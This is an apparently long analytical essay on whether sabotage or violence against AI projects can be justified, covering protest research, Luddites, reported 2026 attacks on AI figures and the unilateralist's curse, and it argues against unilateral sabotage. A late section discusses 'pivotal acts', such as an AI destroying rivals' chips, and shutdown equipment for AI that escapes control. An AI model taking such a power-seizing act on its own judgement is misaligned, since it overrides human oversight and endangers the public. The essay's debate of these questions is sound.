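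Riots in Barcelona in May 2016 reduced support for 15-M, a broad protest movement against austerity. The riots broke out after police evicted squatters from a former bank, while a political survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people who answered before and after the riots began. Support for 15-M was 12 percentage points lower among those who answered afterwards, though it hardly fell among the movement's core supporters.

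Experiments also measure stated support, which may not lead people to join a group or governments to act. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined the outcomes of 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns and found that having an armed group fighting alongside them made no consistent difference to whether they won. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them did tend to have lower participation, and Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns depend on high participation.

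### Damage, injury and missing studies

Much of this research doesn't separate damage to property from harm to people. The riots of 1968 and 1992 included arson, looting and killing, so they can't show how voters would have reacted to property damage alone. The rioters in Barcelona damaged property and fought the police. Experimenters can separate the two by changing one detail of a story, but then they are measuring reactions to a story rather than to real events. There is little good evidence about sabotage that hurts nobody, which is the only kind its more careful defenders want to justify.

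Selection bias is another problem in comparing violent and peaceful groups. Groups may turn to violence because they are already losing, and peaceful movements may grow where a government is already weak. In both cases, the violent groups would fail more often even if violence had no effect. The data may also omit small campaigns that the police crush in their first week.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protest, estimated an 80 per cent chance that violent protests do not work, a 40 per cent chance that they backfire, and a 90 per cent chance that peaceful protests work. Another reader replied that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one. He added that successful violent groups scare people out of calling them violent, and that the winners of revolutions later play down what they did.

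The suspicion has some basis. Someone complained that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct the LessWrong essay, and a reply defending the essay said it left out the best case for violence because somebody might quote it out of context. But the bias can't be complete, because scholars have published papers finding that riots or radical tactics helped, including four of those above. The reviewer's estimates that failure is likely and backfiring a serious possibility seem about right. He admitted that he knew of no decent direct evidence about movements that combine peaceful and violent protest.

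One argument for violence is that it gets attention. A commenter cited the fatal shooting of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, in December 2024, and claimed that the public had not widely condemned it. In an Emerson College poll that month, 68 per cent of voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 per cent called them acceptable, though voters under 30 were almost evenly split. The killing did start a national argument about health insurance, but that doesn't show that insurers now treat patients better.

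### Luddites, farm labourers and arsonists

Soon after the attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts were comparing them to events of the Industrial Revolution (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). The obvious comparison is with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817.

The Luddites began in Nottinghamshire, where stocking-knitters broke the frames of employers who paid low rates or produced shoddy goods. The knitters did not object to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson writes that they partly succeeded: most of the employers agreed to pay better, and wages rose by as much as two shillings a week. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

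The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, failed to keep out machines that did their job. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Luddites murdered a mill owner that April. The following January the authorities at York hanged 17 men. According to Thompson, Yorkshire had five mills with the new finishing machinery in 1806 and 72 in 1817, by which time more than a third of the croppers were out of work.

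The difference fits the replaceability argument. A Nottingham employer could end the attacks by paying more, but a Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his machines would have lost business to one who kept them. Even a frightened owner therefore had reason to keep using his machines and wait for the soldiers.

But machines don't always come back. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, Hobsbawm and George Rudé argue in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was cheap, the machines saved farmers little, and some farmers had never much wanted them. Machine-breakers could win when their opponents had little to lose by giving in. AI companies and the governments that support them have more to lose, because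 they expect to gain a great deal from the technology.

Sabotage by American environmentalists also had mixed results. Between 1996 and 2001, a group linked to the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front committed a series of arsons in the western United States. In 1998 they caused about $12 million of damage at a Colorado ski resort to stop it expanding into forest, but the resort opened the expansion in 2000. An Oregon horse slaughterhouse they burned in 1997, however, never reopened. They injured nobody, but in 2007 a federal court sentenced ten members to between about three and thirteen years in prison.

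The arson closed one slaughterhouse, but other American plants went on killing horses for another ten years. The last three closed in 2007 under state laws in Texas and Illinois. Even then, the horses gained little. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office found that dealers were sending horses to Canada and Mexico instead, and that almost as many American horses went to slaughter in 2010, nearly 138,000, as before the plants closed. Yudkowsky makes the same point about banning AI in one country. One advantage of state law over arson is that legislators can extend it, for example to exports.

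Abrams mentions a more recent case in Germany, where a far-left organisation called the Volcano Group sabotaged a Tesla factory. The attack, in March 2024, stopped production for about a week. A few weeks earlier, residents had voted against the factory's expansion in a non-binding poll. In May, the local council approved a revised expansion that spared part of the forest. The vote seems to have changed the plan, while the sabotage only interrupted the work.

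### The attacks of April 2026

The two attacks of April 2026 described earlier targeted people's homes, so their results offer some evidence about whether frightening people works, but little about whether damaging equipment does.

Someone fired at the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* reports 13 shots, but in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, Gibson says there were at least 15. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, but had not publicly identified a suspect when IBTimes UK reported it.

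The shooting failed to stop the data centre. The city's development commission had already approved the rezoning, and Gibson attended a council meeting that evening and said the attack would not deter him. Peaceful opponents elsewhere were making more progress. According to Wu, in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, Maine's House of Representatives voted that same Monday to block most data centres in the state until November 2027. Maine's legislators are very unlikely to have been giving in to a shooting in Indiana a few hours earlier. Abrams doesn't claim that the attacks led to the moratoriums that fourteen states were considering by June, though she thinks such measures might relieve some of the anger behind the violence.

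The attack on Altman's house happened on 10 April. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb, which set an outside gate alight. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The man was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

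Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the suspect in the attack on Altman's home faces state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered destructive device and an attempt to destroy property with explosives. In May he pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and attempted arson charges, according to Rodriguez. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026) reports that she has also called the case essentially a property crime. That is hard to accept when somebody throws fire at a home at night. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned his hotel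 on his behalf and might have helped him. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* says police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun. The magazine Compact called both incidents apparent assassination attempts, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting was aimed at Altman.

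People who campaign against AI on safety grounds condemned the violence. Yudkowsky wrote that all the leaders on his side were begging their supporters not to be violent, and that he wanted Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night". A commenter had heard that, before the attack, Stop AI and another campaign group, Pause AI, had both rejected the suspect's open interest in violence. Fortune reports that some commentators blamed Stop AI anyway. This kind of confusion would stop moderates from gaining by comparison with radicals.

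Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of faster AI development taunted their opponents for not turning to violence. He takes the taunts as a sign that violence would help those supporters. The taunts are weak evidence, because people also taunt each other for fun, and a reader told him that one of the posts he quoted was a joke.

No one knows whether the attacks changed public opinion about AI. To find out, researchers would need surveys from just before and just after the attacks, as in Barcelona, and a way to separate the attacks' effect from that of everything else people heard about AI that month. The effect on policy is nearly as uncertain. Abrams reports that police have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat, which harms peaceful campaigners, but she doesn't show that the April attacks caused the monitoring.

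Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that in September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at two buildings in Montreal, one belonging to the research institute Mila and the other to an AI company. They damaged property but injured no one, so this case is closer to the Laboratory case than the April attacks were. Wilkins mentions no interruption to research. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, so if the vandals shared that fear, they attacked an ally's institute.

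## Who may judge that the danger is great enough?

Anyone who considers sabotage has to judge how great the danger is, whether stopping one project would reduce it, and whether something gentler would work just as well. Intelligent people who care equally about human life disagree about all three questions. Their disagreement is a reason to leave the decision to a shared procedure, even for someone with no respect for law as such. The employee in the Laboratory case may think that nobody owes the government obedience and still wonder why her judgement should prevail over everyone else's.

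### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the curse with an example in which any one of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so all twenty have to live with the result. The curse is that when any one of many people can act alone, the person who thinks best of the act decides for everyone, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated its value.

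The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, at least in the view of all the other bidders.

Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful act, and *N* the number of people able to carry it out. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

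1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to commit sabotage, the chance that they all refuse is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore about 64 per cent.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly does so |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 64 per cent |
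| 50 | 92 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent |

Each of these people would correctly refuse 19 times out of 20. The curse can arise even if nobody is selfish, reckless or generally biased in favour of acting. Bostrom and colleagues contrast it with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group's average opinion tends to improve as the group grows. The highest estimate tends to get worse, because a larger group has more chances for someone to make a large mistake.

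The 64 per cent figure holds only if the 20 people make errors independently. If they all trusted the same faulty instrument, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one was wrong could be as low as 5 per cent. But their agreement would then add little evidence, because they would all be repeating a single measurement.

The figure also assumes that the act is harmful. If the act would do good, having many people who can do it helps. So we need to know how often sabotage would help in the cases where somebody feels tempted to commit it. Suppose there are 100 such laboratories, and sabotage would reduce the danger in 10 of them and increase it in 90. In each laboratory, 20 employees could disable the machine. Each has a 5 per cent chance of approving harmful sabotage and a 50 per cent chance of approving helpful sabotage, and they judge independently. Somebody would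 then commit sabotage in practically all of the 10 laboratories where it helps, but also in about 58 of the 90 where it does harm.

A majority vote among the 20 employees would prevent nearly all the harmful acts, but it would approve only about four of the ten helpful ones. If sabotage usually helped, such a procedure might block too many helpful acts to be justified. The numbers are invented, but the evidence on private sabotage gives little reason to think that helpful cases are common.

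### Deliberation, caution and deference

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. There are three ways to do this.

People can share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may reveal that the person most optimistic about acting has misread a graph, or that she has seen something the others missed. But discussion takes time, people may not know who else is in a position to act, and some still disagree after hearing everything. A saboteur also faces the problem that her colleagues may stop the plan if she tells them about it.

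Another is for each person to correct her own estimate. She asks what the act is probably worth if she is the only one who favours it, much as a sensible bidder offers less than her own valuation. In one of their models, if only one person could act, she should go ahead if she expected any benefit. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate was at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1, which is the typical size of an error in the model. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse is not a flaw of all agents, since those who know their own fallibility act more cautiously. Few people can do this calculation about a real danger, but the employee can at least ask why colleagues who have read the same evidence have left the machine alone.

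The remaining way is to defer to a group or institution about what to do, while keeping one's own opinion. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person may decide. The rule works even though height has nothing to do with wisdom, because it leaves one person who might make the mistake instead of twenty. So the employee can't dismiss the regulator just by showing that its officials are no cleverer than she is.

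They prefer relying on existing laws or a majority vote to letting the tallest person decide. They also give an example of scientists creating a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

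Deciding who should have a vote is harder. If only people able to disable the machine could vote, the laboratory's neighbours would have no say, although they might die if the voters chose wrongly.

### When one objector can block everything

The same mathematics applies when any one party can block an action. If 20 governments must all approve a measure that would prevent a catastrophe, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse goddess Hel, who promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he had to stay. Their modern example is the veto in the UN Security Council.

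Requiring unanimity would be as unwise as letting anyone act alone. A majority vote avoids both problems, because no one person can force or block the action.

The laboratory may also be acting unilaterally. If twenty laboratories could develop the technology and nineteen consider it too dangerous, the most optimistic one will develop it and the public will bear the risk. National laws don't necessarily prevent this, since the country most optimistic about the technology is the most likely to allow it. The employee could fairly complain that people expect her to show restraint that nobody expected of the laboratory. But if she disables the machine, and the managers repair it and hire guards, the outcome depends on which side is more persistent, whereas a common procedure would restrain both.

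### Would conformity have stopped the good rebels?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission and, as its title suggests, holds that acting unilaterally has mostly been good historically.

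Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. The animals multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Experts can misjudge a danger too. The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then told colleagues when war broke out because he feared that Germany was building one. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

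They also suggest counting more people's opinions. Many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak, even if most of his colleagues would not have. This is reasonable, though anyone could abuse it by counting only a group that agreed with them.

A better distinction between Ellsberg and a saboteur is that Ellsberg gave the public information and left them to decide what to do about the war. If he was wrong about what the documents showed, readers could find out. An employee who publishes the laboratory's safety data also leaves the decision to others, whereas one who disables the machine makes it herself, and her colleagues may learn nothing that would help them correct it. The curse is therefore a weaker objection to whistleblowing than to sabotage, except when a leak could also do permanent damage, for instance by revealing how to make a weapon.

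### Can people trust their own exceptions?

The model of the curse treats mistakes as random. Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) suggests instead that people tend to err in their own favour when they think they have found a justified exception to a moral rule.

Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Would-be rulers may have sincerely believed that they were better than the corrupt people in power, overthrown them, and then used the power for themselves. Those who behaved this way had more descendants. If we have inherited the tendency, a strong feeling that seizing power would be righteous is poor evidence that it would help anyone else. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

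His remedy is a rule against seizing power or committing murder for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The odd wording is deliberate, because if the rule covered only acts that seem beneficial, each person would answer that her own act really is beneficial. He regards the rule as consequentialism "at one meta-level up", so his defence of it resembles rule consequentialism.

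Philosophers test such rules with stories in which killing one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky replies that no human could have that certainty, but admits this seems like "a dodge". He thinks we can be forced into such choices. Every legal system, for example, risks jailing some innocent people in order to jail guilty ones. He also doesn't extend the rule to an artificial mind that lacks the human tendency to be corrupted by power.

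One reader asked him to define corruption and to show that people in power are more corrupt than others. This is a fair request, because the story about our ancestors is speculative. Another pointed out that long chains of consequences are hard to predict anyway, so any reasoner has to rely on rules of thumb. This makes the practical advice easier to accept, since even a perfectly unselfish employee could misjudge what rivals will do after she disables the machine.

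A more troubling objection is that the argument could forbid justified resistance. People who hid fugitives from slavery also believed their case was an exception to the rules. If such a belief can never justify breaking the law, they should have handed the fugitives over.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't have to apply to hiding a fugitive. He directs it at acts that benefit the person who does them, whereas hiding a fugitive brought danger and no power over anybody. He also sees that the right rule depends on which way people err. He imagines creatures who exaggerate the harm they do to others and would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule to look after themselves. Similarly, employees who find it hard to contradict a manager may need encouragement to do so.

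The employee in the Laboratory case will probably lose her job, and perhaps her liberty, if she disables the machine, while the researchers will keep their salaries and reputations if the work continues. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, their belief that the work is safe enough deserves at least as much suspicion as her belief that it isn't. She may also be tempted by the thought of being the person who saved everyone. Everyone at the laboratory therefore has a reason to submit their judgement to people who have nothing to gain from the answer, though it doesn't follow that she should obey.

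### Pivotal acts

The question of who may judge arises in an extreme form in the debate about the first company to build an AI far more capable than people. Some who fear such systems have suggested that the company should use its AI to stop every rival from building a dangerous one. A "pivotal act" is their term for a single act large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the definition is deliberately narrow because people are tempted to apply the term to anything that might help a little. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that destroys the specialised chips that rivals depend on. He doubted that any mild act would be enough.

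In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Critch (2022) agrees that an act of this kind would take a great deal of power and could not be harmless. He concludes that no company should plan one. He objects mainly to the intention to carry one out, which can do damage years before anyone acts on it.

If rivals learn that a company plans to disable their equipment, they will fear that the company may destroy the world by mistake. They then have a reason to rush to carry out their own version of the plan first, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

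The plan also damages trust inside the company, which has to recruit people willing to violate other firms' property and other states' borders. A chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might take a copy of the AI and use it against the company to serve a different idea of the greater good. Outsiders would also have little reason to cooperate with such a firm. In 2022 Critch was relieved that none of the successful laboratories seemed to be planning a pivotal act on its own.

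Critch still thinks humanity needs a large change of direction, but wants many institutions to bring it about through what he calls a pivotal process. In his example, several states and companies make the internet much more secure and install equipment that can shut down machines running an AI that has escaped control. Each would be responsible for a part, and the world would change gradually. He thinks trying to coordinate would be safer and more practical than leaving the change to one company, but he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

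Yudkowsky replied below the post that this alternative also requires force, but less openly. He asked who would run the shutdown equipment, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen a frightening example on purpose because vague proposals sound less scary than they are. He is right that spreading a task among many institutions doesn't make it gentle, but it can change who consents to the force and who can object before anyone uses it. His later proposal for a treaty depends on that difference.

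Another commenter thought Critch had confused two meanings of "safer". A cautious project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself and still leave the world more likely to suffer one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, committees might slow down the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it. Extra steps can also make flaws in a plan harder to see. The commenter also worried that if people treated all talk of pivotal acts as villainous, nobody would think one through in case it proved necessary.

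Another commenter replied that the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook small changes that could add up, and traced much of the disagreement to how likely each side thinks disaster is. A gamble with unpredictable results looks attractive to someone who is almost sure that everyone will die, but someone more hopeful has more to lose from it.

The point about delay is serious. It is a good reason to discuss emergency plans openly and in advance, but a much weaker reason for a company to keep such a plan for its own use. The company would have to be right that its rivals are dangerous, that its own AI is safe, and that nobody else can act in time. It would also be judging both its own work and its competitors' work, and would gain enormous power if it decided in its own favour. Yudkowsky warned about this situation in 2008. If five such companies each had a 5 per cent chance of error,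 the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would be 23 per cent.

### The same permission for the other side

A rule that lets people sabotage any activity they sincerely believe threatens very many lives would also permit sabotage by people who think safety measures are the danger. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar fears that a body set up to control AI would escape democratic and judicial limits and go on to suppress other technologies it considered too dangerous. Haldar argues against creating such a body and doesn't call for attacking it. But someone who shared this fear, and thought such unchecked power usually ends in mass killing, could use the rule to justify disabling the inspectors' equipment.

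*You can't trust violence* (2026), a post by an opponent of AI development who rejects violence, mentions the people who bombed American abortion clinics and claimed to be preventing the murder of unborn children. They were sincere, and by their own count a huge number of lives was at stake. The post also describes the unacceptable risk from AI as "simply a fact". A commenter objected that "unacceptable" is a judgement, and that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts.

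A defender of sabotage can reply that she may act because she is right, not because she is sincere, and that the clinic bombers had no such permission because they were wrong. This position is coherent. The people who hid fugitive slaves and the slave-catchers who hunted them were both sincere, but only the people who hid them were right.

But a rule that permits sabotage only when the saboteur is right is very hard to follow, because everyone who consults it already thinks she is right. In practice people would act on their convictions, just as they would under the rule about sincerity. The argument from symmetry therefore shows why a society can't announce a general permission and expect only the right people to use it, though it doesn't prove that every act of sabotage is wrong. Any workable exception needs conditions that an opponent could check, such as having a document that proves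 managers lied.

If both sides used sabotage, the side that was better at it would win. The blogger nablatheta writes in *Terrorism is bad actually* that when only the state may use force, even a scrawny, unarmed person can sue a large corporation. People who worry about a rich industry have particular reason to value this rule, since they are unlikely to win a contest of force against it.

### Captured and slow institutions

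These arguments depend on somebody being available to make a better decision. A regulator whose officials hope for jobs in the industry may approve whatever the industry wants. Its approval is then weak evidence about the danger, and the employee has less reason to revise her own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* finds a common pattern in past violence against technologies and their makers. The attackers thought a technology was doing concentrated harm, could identify who was responsible, and believed that institutions offered them no remedy. Governments should therefore keep real channels for complaint open. But people can be wrong about both the harm and the lack of a remedy.

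If the regulator is corrupt, courts, legislators and journalists can still judge the danger, and they are unlikely all to share its bias. If there is no time to approach them, the employee can still ask her colleagues. If each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving sabotage, the chance that at least two do so is about 26 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is under 8 per cent. An employee who acted only if two others agreed would avoid most of the mistakes in the table, and consulting them might take only an hour.

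The colleagues have to reach their opinions separately, however. If she asks only friends who already share her fears, she will find accomplices but learn very little. It would be better to ask someone who has defended the project. Agreement among the colleagues would make them less likely to be wrong, but it would not give any of them legitimate standing to rule on other people's work.

The curse applies much less if the managers are hiding results that show a far greater danger, because the regulator approved the work and the other employees did nothing without having seen those results. She may still have misread them, which is a further reason to stop the work only until others can check them.
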